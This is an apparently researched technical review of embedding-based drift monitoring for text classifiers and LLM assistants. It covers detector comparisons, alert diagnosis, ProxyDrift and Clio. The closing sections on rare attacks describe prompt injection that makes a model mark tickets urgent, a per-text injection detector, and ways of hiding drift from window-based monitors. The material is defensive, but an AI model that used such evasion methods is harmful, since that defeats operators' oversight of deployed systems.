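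Evidently AI maintains the library it tested and runs a cloud product alongside it, but it had little reason to favour any of the five detectors because the library includes them all. It describes the work as "not academic research". The main limitation is that it plotted each score against the amount of added drift but did not compare false-alarm rates. A score that rises slowly as drift increases can still be the better detector if it hardly varies when there is no drift.

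Greco and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 17 combinations of dataset and classifier for text, images and speech. They compared DriftLens with MMD, LSDD, KS and the Cramér–von Mises test (CVM). CVM adds up the squared gaps between two distributions, whereas KS takes the largest gap. In most cases the drift was a category the classifier had never seen, making up 5% to 20% of a window. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of the share of drift-free windows in which it raised no alarm and the share of drifted windows in which it raised one.

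| Datasets | DriftLens | MMD | LSDD | KS | CVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Smaller | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

DriftLens was best in 15 of the 17 cases, but the researchers who ran the comparison also built DriftLens, and the false-alarm rates were not equal. DriftLens used a threshold that removed the top 1% of scores, while the other detectors used a p-value of 0.05. The researchers also limited MMD to about 14,000 baseline items and LSDD to about 8,500, so that each check would finish within 30 seconds. The combined score makes it hard to correct for the unequal false-alarm rates, because a detector that is right on 95% of windows without drift and 41% of windows with drift scores 0.57, and so does one with those numbers reversed.

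The thresholds may account for part of DriftLens's lead. All the detectors used the classifier's training data as the baseline, and a classifier's internal vectors usually differ a little between items it trained on and new ones. DriftLens set its threshold by comparing held-out data with the training data, so the threshold already allowed for that difference. The other detectors' p-values did not allow for it. This would produce false alarms like those KS and CVM raised on one image dataset, which became more common as the windows grew. MMD with a threshold set from held-out data might come much closer to DriftLens.

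### The missing comparison with cluster histograms

No published study appears to compare JSD on cluster histograms with these detectors on text at equal false-alarm rates. Gupta and colleagues compared embeddings rather than detectors, and Liu and colleagues compared ways of making bins. It is therefore unclear whether the cluster monitor detects more or less drift than MMD or a classifier on real traffic.

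A company can compare the detectors using data it already has. It sets aside several thousand baseline texts, draws a few hundred windows without drift from them, and sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of that detector's scores on those windows. It then mixes in texts from a topic that it removed from the baseline beforehand, so that they make up 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of a window, and counts the alarms. The test should also include a change within a topic, such as refunds replacing invoices, because the main weakness of cluster histograms is that they can miss changes inside a cluster, and a test with only new topics would not reveal this.

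The cluster monitor will probably be good at detecting changes in the mix of familiar topics but bad at detecting changes inside clusters. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) fits a separate one-class classifier to each cluster and checks whether new data still fit it, so that large clusters can't hide drift in small ones. A simpler option is to keep the histogram for daily scores and train a flexible classifier on the same embeddings once a week. If the classifier finds a clear difference that the histogram missed, the clusters are probably too coarse.

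| Detector | Sensitivity | Cost | Explanation offered | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | Good for a new topic far from the average | Very low | Almost none | Changes that cancel out |
| Tests on each coordinate | Good for a large change in a few coordinates | Low to moderate | Which coordinates moved, though they rarely have a clear meaning | Changes in correlation |
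| MMD | Any change, with enough texts and a suitable σ | High, or moderate with random features | Little without further analysis | Differences much smaller than σ |
| Classifier | Any change it can learn, but weak with few texts | Training for every window | Live texts least like the baseline | Small windows and rare topics |
| Fréchet distance | Changes in average, spread and correlation | Low once the baseline is summarised | Scores for each predicted category in DriftLens | Changes that preserve mean and covariance |
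| JSD on cluster histograms | Good for changes in the mix of topics | Low | Which clusters grew or shrank | Changes inside a cluster |

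## Finding the cause of an alert

When the drift score exceeds its threshold, an engineer knows that the mix of texts has changed but not why. A product launch and a broken contact form can produce the same score, but only the form needs repair. The engineer finds the clusters that contributed most to the score, reads the texts in them, and looks for an event that explains the change.

### From the score to the texts

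The engineer first ranks the clusters by their contribution to the divergence, using the per-cluster formula given earlier. In the four-cluster example, mobile-app problems account for 78% of the score and billing for 17%.

Shares can mislead because growth in one cluster lowers the shares of the others, even if customers write about those subjects as often as before. Suppose the company normally receives 1,000 tickets a day and received 1,200 on the day of the alert. Login problems fell from 30% to 25% of tickets, but there were 300 of them on both days. Mobile-app tickets tripled from 100 to 300, so they are the ones to read.

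The engineer then compares a random sample of live texts from that cluster with a sample of its baseline texts. If the 200 extra tickets are all about card readers, a random sample of 20 live tickets will include about 13 of them, and the cause will be obvious within minutes. Small changes are harder to find this way. If a cluster grows from 10% to 11% of traffic, only about a tenth of its texts are new, and a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of the new ones.

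When the change is small, it helps to sort the cluster's texts before reading them, for example by their distance from the centroid or by the score of a classifier trained to separate old texts from new ones. The texts at the top of the list are more unusual than the cluster as a whole, so the engineer still needs a random sample from the cluster to judge how common they are.

### Distinctive terms

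A list of distinctive words summarises more texts than anyone can read. TF-IDF, which appeared earlier as an embedding, can produce one. A simple version gives each word w the score

f · ln(N / (1 + n))

where f is the share of the cluster's live texts that contain the word, N is the number of baseline texts, and n is the number of baseline texts that contain the word. With 10,000 baseline tickets, the mobile-app cluster might give:

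| Word | Baseline tickets with the word | Share of the cluster's live tickets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9,500 | 95% | 0.05 |
| app | 1,000 | 50% | 1.15 |
| reader | 10 | 55% | 3.75 |

Taking n from the baseline matters because "reader" is now a common word, and it would score only about 1.1 if the team counted words in the 1,200 live tickets instead. Counting each ticket once stops a single long error log from dominating the list.

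Word lists miss changes in how people write. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) presents an IBM tool that also compares grammatical patterns and how often names of people or organisations appear. To explain why a single text counts as drifted, the tool hides one word at a time and recomputes the text's score. When a detector built on insurance reviews flagged a news sentence about sleeping badly, this method identified "parents" and "sleep" among the words responsible. The method suits detectors that score each text separately. In a cluster monitor, hiding one word usually leaves the text in the same cluster, so the engineer would have to track the text's distance from the centroid instead.

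A language model can describe the difference between two sets of texts in a sentence, but a plausible description may be wrong. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after a modification, generates one hypothesis for each group of prompts, and tests whether that hypothesis distinguishes the two sets of outputs. It also limits the expected share of false discoveries. The same approach could test a statement such as "more live tickets mention pairing a device" on tickets that were not used to generate it.

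### What a UMAP plot can show

Many monitoring tools also offer a map of the embeddings. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) plots each text as a point in two dimensions and is designed to keep texts with similar embeddings close together. In a 2023 demonstration, Fiddler applied it to newsgroup posts embedded with Ada-002, using a baseline of 2,500 posts on five topics. The drift score rose to about 0.5 when production posts came only from science and religion, and to 0.75 when they came only from religion. On the map, each topic formed a recognisable group of points, and the production posts appeared in the groups for their own topics.

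This was an easy case because Fiddler had created the shift and knew which topics to look for, but some baseline posts still landed outside their topic's island. Fiddler suggests that reducing the embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to two may have caused this, or that the posts could belong to real subgroups. The plot doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the posts.

UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the gaps between islands and the islands' sizes are poor guides to distance and spread in the original space. A new topic can also be hard to see, because a program that adds live texts to an existing map normally places them near their closest baseline neighbours. Card-reader tickets could therefore land among app tickets even if the two are far apart in the original space. Fitting a new map to the baseline and live texts together might give the new tickets their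 own island, but the layout would differ from last week's.

A UMAP plot is useful for choosing groups of texts to read, particularly when a cluster seems to contain several subjects, though Fiddler acknowledges that UMAP gives no quantitative measure of drift. The plot should include equal numbers of baseline and live texts, since a larger set looks denser even when nothing has changed.

### Checking releases and the pipeline

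The timing of a change helps narrow down its cause. If the cluster's hourly share jumps between 2 and 3 p.m., a software release is a likely cause, while a gradual rise over three weeks suggests a change among customers. Splitting the cluster by source can also help. Seegmiller and Preum found larger-than-average differences in chatbot prompts between user groups and locations, as well as over time, so customer group and country are sensible first splits, along with language and app version.

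The engineer then compares the time and source of the change with the release notes and the pipeline's logs, which should cover the contact form, the filters, the preprocessing and the encoder version. A mismatch between encoder versions can go unnoticed in search systems too. Microsoft notes that queries still return results, but less relevant ones.

A release on the same day as an alert may be a coincidence. The engineer can test this with a replay, which runs 1,000 raw texts from before the release through both the old and new pipelines. If the new pipeline puts many of them in different clusters, it caused at least part of the drift. If the sample contains only texts that the old filters let through, the replay can miss a filtering change, such as a spam filter that has stopped working. Comparing the number of texts before and after each filter would reveal that.

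### Repair, relabel, retrain or accept

The right response depends on the cause and on how well the model handles the new texts:

| Finding | Response | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the form, a filter or the encoder | Repair it and process the affected texts again | Keep |
| A bot or one customer's script | Block it, or count it once | Keep |
| New texts that the model handles well | Leave the model alone | Replace with one that includes the new texts |
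| New texts that fit the old categories but cause errors | Label examples and retrain | Replace after testing the new model |
| New texts that fit no category | Add a category, relabel old examples and retrain | Replace after testing the new model |

To distinguish the last three cases, the company needs correct labels for a sample of the new texts. With 200 labels, it can estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within roughly 4 percentage points. The sample should come from the affected cluster, because 200 tickets drawn from all traffic on the day of the alert would include only about 33 card-reader tickets, compared with about 133 from the mobile-app cluster.

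Madaan and colleagues propose using drift, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide when to retrain. Retraining automatically after every alert would be risky, because a fault in the pipeline would put bad data into the training set. Retraining can also fail when the new texts are genuine. Until the company adds a hardware category, its agents have to file card-reader tickets under something else, perhaps "bugs". A classifier retrained on those labels would learn to repeat the mistake, so the company has to relabel the tickets before retraining.

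Accepting a new baseline stops the alarm whether or not the model works well. A team should therefore record who accepted it and what evidence they had. It should also keep the old baseline to measure how far traffic has moved since the original tests.

### An alert on a design platform

Gupta and colleagues describe a diagnosis of this kind at an online design platform that used Fiddler's monitor for its search queries. An encoder turned each query into 384 numbers. The monitor compared a baseline of 500,000 queries with 1.3 million live queries, in daily windows over two and a half months.

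The drift score rose in the fifth week, mainly because of one cluster. The queries in that cluster were gibberish or in languages other than English, which helped the platform trace the drift to a change in its data pipeline.

The case shows why reading the texts should come before retraining. From the score alone, the platform might have concluded that its users had started searching for different things. The case also fits the earlier geometric argument that texts unrelated to any cluster tend to end up in the same one. Gibberish and ordinary foreign-language queries have little in common except that both are unlike typical English queries.

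This case is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. It is one success, reported mostly by people who worked for the vendor, with no count of false alerts or missed changes. Gibberish is also easy to recognise, and an engineer might have needed much longer to diagnose a modest change in what people wanted to design. A simple count of queries by language might also have caught part of this problem.

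### ProxyDrift and texts that nobody may read

Some companies can't follow this procedure because their staff are not allowed to read the texts. ProxyDrift (Levit et al., August 2026), the Microsoft system mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by comparing 21 labelled dimensions instead of clusters. It monitors an assistant that creates and edits documents.

A language model inside the restricted environment assigns 17 of the labels, including the user's intent (25 possible values), the subject area (21), and the levels of formality and urgency. Ordinary software records the other four: the query's length in characters and in words, its language, and the types of material attached to it. Only the labels leave the environment, and scheduled jobs turn them into daily histograms.

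ProxyDrift mainly compares live traffic with the offline test set that developers use to try out changes to the assistant. For each dimension, it computes the base-2 Jensen–Shannon distance. Levit and colleagues chose this measure because it rises sharply when a category is common in one set and missing from the other.

They then convert the distance d into an alignment score:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / d_shuffled)

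To find d_shuffled, the system randomly reassigns the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances from live traffic. For example, if 80% of the test queries ask for a Word file and 20% for an Excel file, a shuffle may swap the two shares. A score of 1 means the histograms are identical, and Levit and colleagues call scores of at least two thirds "good" and those below one third "bad". The overall score is a weighted average over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the system reduces the weight of any dimension that largely repeats information from others.

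This shuffling resembles a permutation test but does not test for drift. ProxyDrift shuffles whole shares between categories, not individual texts between the two sets, so the number of texts has no effect on the score.

Suppose 90% of live queries ask for Word and 10% for Excel, while the test set is split 80% to 20%. The alignment is 0.68, or "good", whether the test set has 50 queries or 50,000. The difference could easily be due to chance with 50 queries, but not with 50,000. If live traffic is instead split 52% to 48% and the test set 50% to 50%, swapping the test set's equal shares changes nothing, so d equals d_shuffled and the alignment is 0, even though the histograms are almost the same. The score is a reasonable check that the same categories are large or small in both sets, but an alarm still needs a threshold based on sampling noise.

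### An outdated test set for Excel

Levit and colleagues applied the score to requests for Excel files, using a week of live traffic from April 2026 as the reference. The old test set, which staff had assembled by hand to cover the product's functions, scored 0.284. They then generated two sets of about 1,000 label combinations each from the live histograms. For the first set, which scored 0.897, they drew each dimension independently. For the second, which scored 0.917, they preserved the relationships between dimensions.

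The generated sets' high scores are unsurprising, because the researchers drew the sets from the same histograms they used to score them. They attribute the second set's small lead to the relationships it preserved, but the score compares one dimension at a time, so the lead may be chance. The 0.897 also shows a weakness in the score. Independent draws can produce combinations that hardly any real user would ask for, such as a legal document in a casual tone, but these barely lower the score.

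The assistant scored higher on the old test set than on the aligned one. A language model rated the assistant's documents from 1 to 5. Average accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the aligned one, and reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44.

The mismatch in categories may not explain the whole difference. A language model wrote the queries in the aligned set from their labels, whereas people curated the old set by hand, so the two sets differed in style as well as subject. In a separate test, another language model distinguished synthetic queries from human ones 54% of the time without hints, which is close to guessing, and 65% of the time when given hints about what to look for. Reweighting the old queries to match live traffic would have separated the effects of subject and style, at least for categories in the old set.

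Labels also helped the developers find a fault in how Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, answers questions about Excel files. Users complained somewhat more often when an answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, although none of the four differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developers followed this lead and found, by inspecting the software, that it had been dropping some of this information to save space before passing the file to the model. After they restored formulas, filter settings and other details, Copilot gave satisfactory answers in 8 of 20 sampled cases that had drawn complaints.

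### Clusters or named categories

Clusters are better than a fixed list of categories for discovering unexpected topics, as long as someone can read the texts. For example, card-reader tickets may enlarge an existing cluster, and someone who reads a small sample can then see what they are. In a fixed list, they would go under "other" or the closest existing label. A rise in "other" is a useful warning, but staff who can't read the texts would struggle to decide which category to add.

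Named categories are easier to read than clusters, and they can separate properties that clusters mix together, such as subject and urgency. However, their reliability depends on the model that assigns them. To check the labels' consistency, Levit and colleagues had a language model write queries from 450 sets of labels and then had the classifier label those queries. The average mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.282 with the first list of categories. It fell to 0.158 after they merged confusing categories and rewrote definitions. The classifier still tended to label rare emotions, such as curiosity and uncertainty, as "neutral".

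An error of this kind makes drift look smaller if it stays constant. If the classifier recognises only half of all uncertain queries, a rise from 4% to 8% looks like a rise from 2% to 4%. If a new version of the classifier recognises more of them, the histogram changes even though users have not, much as it does when the encoder changes. The consistency check can't catch every error, because the model that writes the queries and the one that labels them may make the same mistake about a category.

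Labelling usually costs more than clustering, since a language model has to process every interaction and sometimes redo its answer to fit the required format, but many companies can afford it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated that *Clio*, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its assistant, Claude, costs $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations. At that rate, processing 17,000 texts a day would cost about $8 a day.

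Clio combines the two approaches. A language model summarises each conversation, k-means groups embeddings of the summaries, and a language model then names the groups. This can reveal unexpected topics without anyone reading conversations. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably less tidy. Each run fits new clusters, so Clio would suit a monthly search for new topics better than daily drift scoring.

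A monitor can expose private details even when it displays only summaries. TF-IDF favours rare words, so it can pick out a customer's name or account number. A team can limit the problem by showing only terms that appear in texts from, say, at least 20 customers. Clio similarly discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. It also instructs its language models to leave out private details and checks the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that cluster summaries can still leak personal details despite several layers of such safeguards. It therefore makes sense to limit access to summaries and term lists as well as to the texts.

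ProxyDrift's fixed labels reveal less than free-text summaries, because the language model can't copy a name into a label such as "high urgency". Rare combinations of labels could still identify someone in a small group of users. For a company whose support staff already read the tickets, clusters seem better as the main monitor, with a few named categories for properties the company cares about. If nobody is allowed to read the texts, named categories are safer, but the team will find new topics more slowly.

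### Comparing prompts with stored documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software embeds the user's prompt, finds stored passages with similar embeddings, and gives the prompt and passages to a language model. A change in users' questions matters most for this kind of system if the stored documents don't cover the new questions.

AWS's *Monitor embedding drift for LLMs deployed from Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2024) describes a monitor that reduces the embeddings of a system's documents with PCA, keeping enough dimensions for 95% of the variance, and clusters them with k-means. It then assigns each prompt to a document cluster, measures the prompt's distance from the centroid, and tracks the mean, median and standard deviation of these distances over time. If the distances grow, users may be asking about subjects that the documents cover poorly. In AWS's example the distances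 shrank, which suggests better coverage.

This method uses clusters differently from the JSD monitor. It replaces the baseline with the documents and measures how far prompts are from them, rather than how the cluster shares have changed. AWS tracks the shares over time separately but does not combine them into a Jensen–Shannon score.

AWS notes that the absolute distances are hard to interpret and recommends following the trend. Even the trend can mislead, because a question about pairing a card reader may be close to the centroid of the mobile-app documents even if none of them explains how to pair one. The similarity between a prompt and the best passage the search finds is a more direct measure, and AWS's sample application records those scores too. AWS also compares snapshots by the total squared distance from the texts to the centroids, but that total grows with the number of texts,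 so a team should compare the average squared distance instead.

If the distances rise, the engineer can read the prompts farthest from any document and check whether the documents answer them. If they don't, the engineer can fix the problem by writing the missing documents, without retraining the language model.

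## Whether a drift score warns of model failure

A drift score measures how far the cluster shares have moved, but accuracy also depends on how well the model handles the clusters that grew. The same score can therefore accompany a loss or a gain. Suppose two companies both see the histograms of the four-cluster example, with a divergence of 0.0308 bits, but use different classifiers:

| Cluster | Baseline | Production | Accuracy of classifier A | Accuracy of classifier B |
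|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 95% | 90% |
| Login problems | 0.30 | 0.25 | 90% | 88% |
| Bugs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 92% | 92% |
| Mobile app | 0.10 | 0.25 | 60% | 97% |

Classifier A's overall accuracy falls from 89.4% to 84.4%, because traffic has moved to the cluster it handles worst. Classifier B's rises from 90.5% to 91.7%. As long as accuracy within each cluster stays the same, the overall change is

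Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) aⱼ

where aⱼ is the classifier's accuracy in cluster j. The formula for the divergence doesn't contain aⱼ, so no threshold on the drift score can separate the two companies.

Under the same assumption, overall accuracy can't change by more than the total variation times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst clusters. For classifier A, this limit is 0.15 × 35 = 5.25 percentage points, close to the actual loss of 5. For classifier B, it is 1.35 points. If a classifier is about equally accurate on every cluster, a new mix of familiar topics can't lower its overall accuracy by much.

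### Weighting clusters by accuracy

Teams should weight clusters by measured accuracy. They can do this by labeling a sample of baseline tickets from each cluster, computing aⱼ, and showing the expected accuracy, Σ qⱼaⱼ, next to the drift score. With 200 labels per cluster, the estimated 5-point loss for classifier A has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Almost all of that margin comes from the mobile-app cluster, so any further labels should go there.

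This estimate assumes that accuracy within each cluster hasn't changed, which can be far from true when a new topic appears. Suppose two thirds of the production tickets in the mobile-app cluster are about card readers, and classifier B gets every one of them wrong. Its accuracy in that cluster drops from 97% to about 32%, and its overall accuracy drops to 75.5%. The weighted estimate is still 91.7%, so the dashboard shows a small gain even though accuracy has fallen by 15 points. Weighting works when familiar topics become more or less common, but when the topic may be new, the team needs fresh labels from the cluster that grew.

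In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a finer version of the same idea, called importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble current inputs. Their model predicted which users of a music service would cancel. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cancelling users it finds, and compared the error with that of simply assuming no change:

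| What changed | Error with weighting | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| A fault set activity to zero for half of the records | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Weighting worked very well when the users had changed, but it made the estimate worse when a pipeline fault made active users look inactive. It treated them like people who had stopped listening and were likely to cancel. A contact form that cuts off the start of every message could cause the same error in a text monitor. The shortened tickets might move to other clusters, and the estimate would apply those clusters' old accuracies to them. A team should therefore rule out a pipeline fault before it trusts the weighted estimate.

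Any formula that estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled live data has to assume something about how the data has drifted. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same labelled baseline and unlabelled live data can fit two different error rates, one if the drift is label shift and another if P(Y|X) has stayed fixed, so a method that is right in one case is wrong in the other. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds that people usually can't verify that P(Y|X) has stayed fixed without testing for it explicitly, which requires new labels.

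Neither the drift score nor the weighted estimate detects pure concept drift. In the earlier example of refunds moving to a new team, if refunds make up 8% of tickets and the classifier used to get 95% of them right, accuracy drops by 7.6 points while the drift score stays at the noise floor. Adding the model's own uncertainty to the monitor wouldn't help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies models that rank company shares and proves that, under pure concept drift, no combination of error predictions made from the inputs detects the change better than chance. A random sample of 200 labelled tickets would probably detect the drop, because its margin of error is about 4 points.

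### Studies that measured both drift and performance

There is little evidence on how often drift and model failure coincide in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, of which 24 report offline or controlled tests and only nine report an evaluation in live production. Levit and colleagues leave to future work whether ProxyDrift's dimensions correlate with the quality of live answers.

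The most encouraging result for text comes from Amazon. Khaki and colleagues took a classifier that decides whether a sentence is about shopping and compared its training data with about three years of later data, month by month. Drift, measured by MMD on BERT embeddings, had a correlation of −0.65 with the classifier's ROC-AUC and 0.77 with its loss.

These correlations are respectable, but a correlation of −0.65 means drift accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in ROC-AUC. Drift also rose over the three years while performance fell, and two series with opposite trends will correlate negatively even if neither affects the other. Comparing month-to-month changes would have been a stricter test.

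Even when a drift score doesn't reliably warn of failure, it may help identify which texts to label next. Khaki and colleagues also took the production texts that differed most from another model's training data, labelled them with a larger model, and retrained that model on them. On a test set made up entirely of inputs that the system had wrongly accepted, the share it still accepted fell from 73% to 60%. Choosing texts from clusters missing from the training data lowered it to 62%.

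Results on data other than text are less encouraging. *McUDI* (2024) examines two IT operations datasets, one on computing jobs and one on disks. The number of input features that had shifted was unrelated to whether the model had degraded. KS tests caught most of the real drift, including 90% on the jobs data, but they also flagged nearly every batch that had no drift.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector flagged the first wave after a delay, but the ROC-AUC of a model for detecting 14 conditions hardly changed.

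The ROC-AUC was an average over 14 conditions, so it doesn't prove that the alarm was harmless. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single conditions were more sensitive. An average over known conditions may also miss a new disease that the model has no label for, just as a ticket classifier's accuracy on its old categories would look fine on the day the card reader launched. Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat drift as a reason to re-evaluate the model, which seems right because an alarm without a fall in measured performance can mean that the team is measuring the wrong thing.

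A low drift score may be more informative than a high one. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports that performance stayed consistent while the drift score was in its normal range and became less predictable outside it. This is roughly what one would expect when concept drift is rare, because a model should do about as well as before if the inputs look the same and the right answers haven't changed. Unfamiliar inputs may be easier or harder for it.

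The clearest test of harmless drift is from November 2026. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts, two of them in text. The models were classifiers that learn from a table of examples without retraining, and for text and images the table held embeddings. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, and set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 5% when nothing had changed. MMD gave these results:

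| Shift | Change in accuracy | Batches in which MMD raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census records) | +9.4 points | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews (text) | −1.5 points | 34% |
| Civil Comments (text) | −7.4 points | 91% |
| All seven harmful shifts, average | | 94% |
| All seven harmless shifts, average | | 83% |

MMD's alarms correctly indicated drift, since all 14 shifts were real. But an engineer who took them as warnings of model failure would have been misled most of the time on the harmless shifts, including one that made the model perform much better.

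Nguyen and colleagues explain this by generalizing the two-company example. Accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but an input monitor responds to movement anywhere. They prove that such a monitor can't track harm perfectly.

Their own detector briefly retrains the end of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch while still predicting correctly on a labelled set. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the labelled set. With one of the two models they tested, the detector flagged 95% of harmful batches but still flagged 43% of harmless ones. That is a much better trade-off, although they tuned the detector using known shifted data.

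How much accuracy drift costs also depends on the model. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained several kinds of model on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and on scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, then tested them on later years. The models that relied on narrow, highly distinctive features were the most accurate at first but lost accuracy fastest, while frozen pretrained encoders started with lower accuracy and lost it more slowly. A monitor with a separate encoder would compute the same drift score whichever of these models was in use, so a company that replaces its classifier should remeasure how much accuracy the new one loses at a given score.

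Signals from the model's output can track its quality more closely than input drift scores do. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) found that neither the Fréchet distance nor MMD reliably predicted a classifier's accuracy on new data, but the change in its average confidence predicted it much better.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge model's ratings of a language model's answers. The classifier used each answer's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They then averaged the predictions within categories of real conversations. For several models, the averages tracked the judge's ratings closely, with correlations of up to 0.91, but for others they did not. Where the method works, it could supply the accuracy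 weights for clusters that have few labels, but it would reproduce the judge's mistakes and can't detect pure concept drift.

### A three-month warning in Amazon reviews

In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, Bruin (2025) measured how much advance notice two families of drift measures gave. Vector distances, such as Euclidean distance, measure how far new vectors lie from a running average. Distribution measures, such as JSD, compare the distribution of values in each coordinate and average the results over all coordinates.

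Bruin used a warning level of 0.25 for both families. On average, the vector distances crossed it 87 days before performance (ROC-AUC) began to fall, and the distribution measures crossed it 34 days after. ROC-AUC stayed near 0.99 until 2020 and reached a low of 0.58 in mid-2022.

The experiment replayed about 110,000 public Amazon fashion reviews through a recommendation model that Bruin had trained on the earliest ones, although the thesis calls this a deployed system. The thesis describes each record as a user, a product, a positive or negative rating and a date, so the vectors seem to represent customers and products more than the wording of reviews. This makes the experiment weak evidence about text.

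The 12-day margin in lead time is also less reliable than it looks. Bruin averages over several episodes of decline, but the year-by-year account contains only one large fall. The vector distances were noisy and often high well before any decline, so they would tend to be high before a failure even if they didn't predict it. In Bruin's synthetic tests, the vector distances had reached 72% of their possible increase at a quarter of the maximum drift, compared with 28% for the distribution measures, so a shared threshold of 0.25 favours the vector distances.

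A lower threshold wouldn't have helped the distribution measures detect the change, however. When the vector distances gave a warning in late 2020, the distribution measures were at about 0.05, the bottom of their normal range.

A cluster monitor might have done better or worse than Bruin's histograms, which reacted late. Both methods compare distributions, but Bruin used a separate histogram for each coordinate and no clusters.

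The correlations over time give a better idea of what to expect from a drift score. Between 2015 and 2019, the correlation between drift and ROC-AUC was −0.10. It was −0.25 in 2020, −0.68 in 2021, and −0.96 in 2022 and 2023. Small changes in the score were nearly unrelated to performance, and the correlation became strong only after both had changed a great deal. By then, a modest sample of labels would also have been enough to detect the problem.

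### Rare attacks

Deliberate misuse is harder to detect because a few texts can do serious damage while barely changing the drift score. Suppose someone finds a wording that makes the company's language model mark any ticket as urgent, and tickets with this wording come to make up 1% of traffic. If they all fall in a cluster that holds 10% of the baseline, that cluster's share rises to 10.9% and the divergence is only about 0.0001 nats.

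With 10 clusters, a 1% false-alarm rate and a very large baseline, the noise formula given earlier implies that each window needs roughly 15,000 texts, about 150 of them attacks, for a 50% chance of detecting the change. With a baseline of 2,500 texts, even an unlimited number of live texts would give only about a 4% chance of an alarm, because the baseline's sampling error is larger than the change.

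An attacker who spreads the attack over a longer period is even harder to detect. The divergence falls with the square of the attack's share of traffic, so at 0.1% of traffic the monitor needs about 1.5 million texts for an even chance of detecting it. That window would contain 1,500 attack texts, ten times as many as before. Detection is harder if the attack texts scatter over many clusters and easier if they all land in a small one. If they all land in a cluster that holds 1% of the baseline, the monitor needs only about 2,000 texts for an even chance of detecting an attack at 1% of traffic.

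Reading a random sample of texts is more effective than any of these methods. If 1% of texts are attacks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the reader still has to recognise it.

### Detectors that score each text

A detector that scores each input separately can flag an attack before it becomes common. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one for prompt injections, which are texts that make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The detector embeds a clean and a suspect version of a prompt, and flags the suspect version if the cosine distance between their embeddings is too large. On 51,603 pairs, it was 91% to 96% accurate, depending on the encoder, with an average false-positive rate of 2.9%.

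Half of the test pairs contained an attack. If only 170 of a day's 17,000 texts were attacks, the paper's average rates would mean catching about 155 of them and flagging about 490 harmless texts, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag only sends the text to a second, more expensive check, but not if the flag blocks the customer.

A more serious obstacle is that the test compares each injected prompt with its clean counterpart, whereas a company that receives an email from a stranger has no clean version to compare it with. The method also isn't "zero-shot" in the usual sense, because the researchers first fine-tuned the encoders on labelled pairs. Its threshold is set to flag roughly half of all inputs, which suits the test set but would need to change for traffic in which attacks are rare. The results show that injections measurably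 move embeddings, but this falls short of a working filter for live traffic.

Scoring texts one at a time can miss a surge of ordinary-looking texts that a cluster histogram would detect. A thousand fraudulent refund requests may each look like an ordinary one, so none gets a high score, but together they enlarge the refund cluster. A histogram can in turn miss a few unusual texts, so a company that expects both kinds of abuse needs both detectors.

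### Hiding drift and poisoning the baseline

An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to evade it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that some drift stays hidden from most detectors that compare two windows, including those with a fixed baseline. Such a detector compares only the average distribution in each window, so it can't detect changes that cancel out within a window, whichever divergence it uses and however much data it has. In experiments with MMD, detection failed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

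Hinder and colleagues suggest combining detectors as a defence, because a change that cancels out over one window length usually doesn't cancel out over another. This is another reason to run hourly and daily scores side by side. They also say that hidden drift of this kind may be numerically unstable, so an attacker might struggle to maintain it in real traffic.

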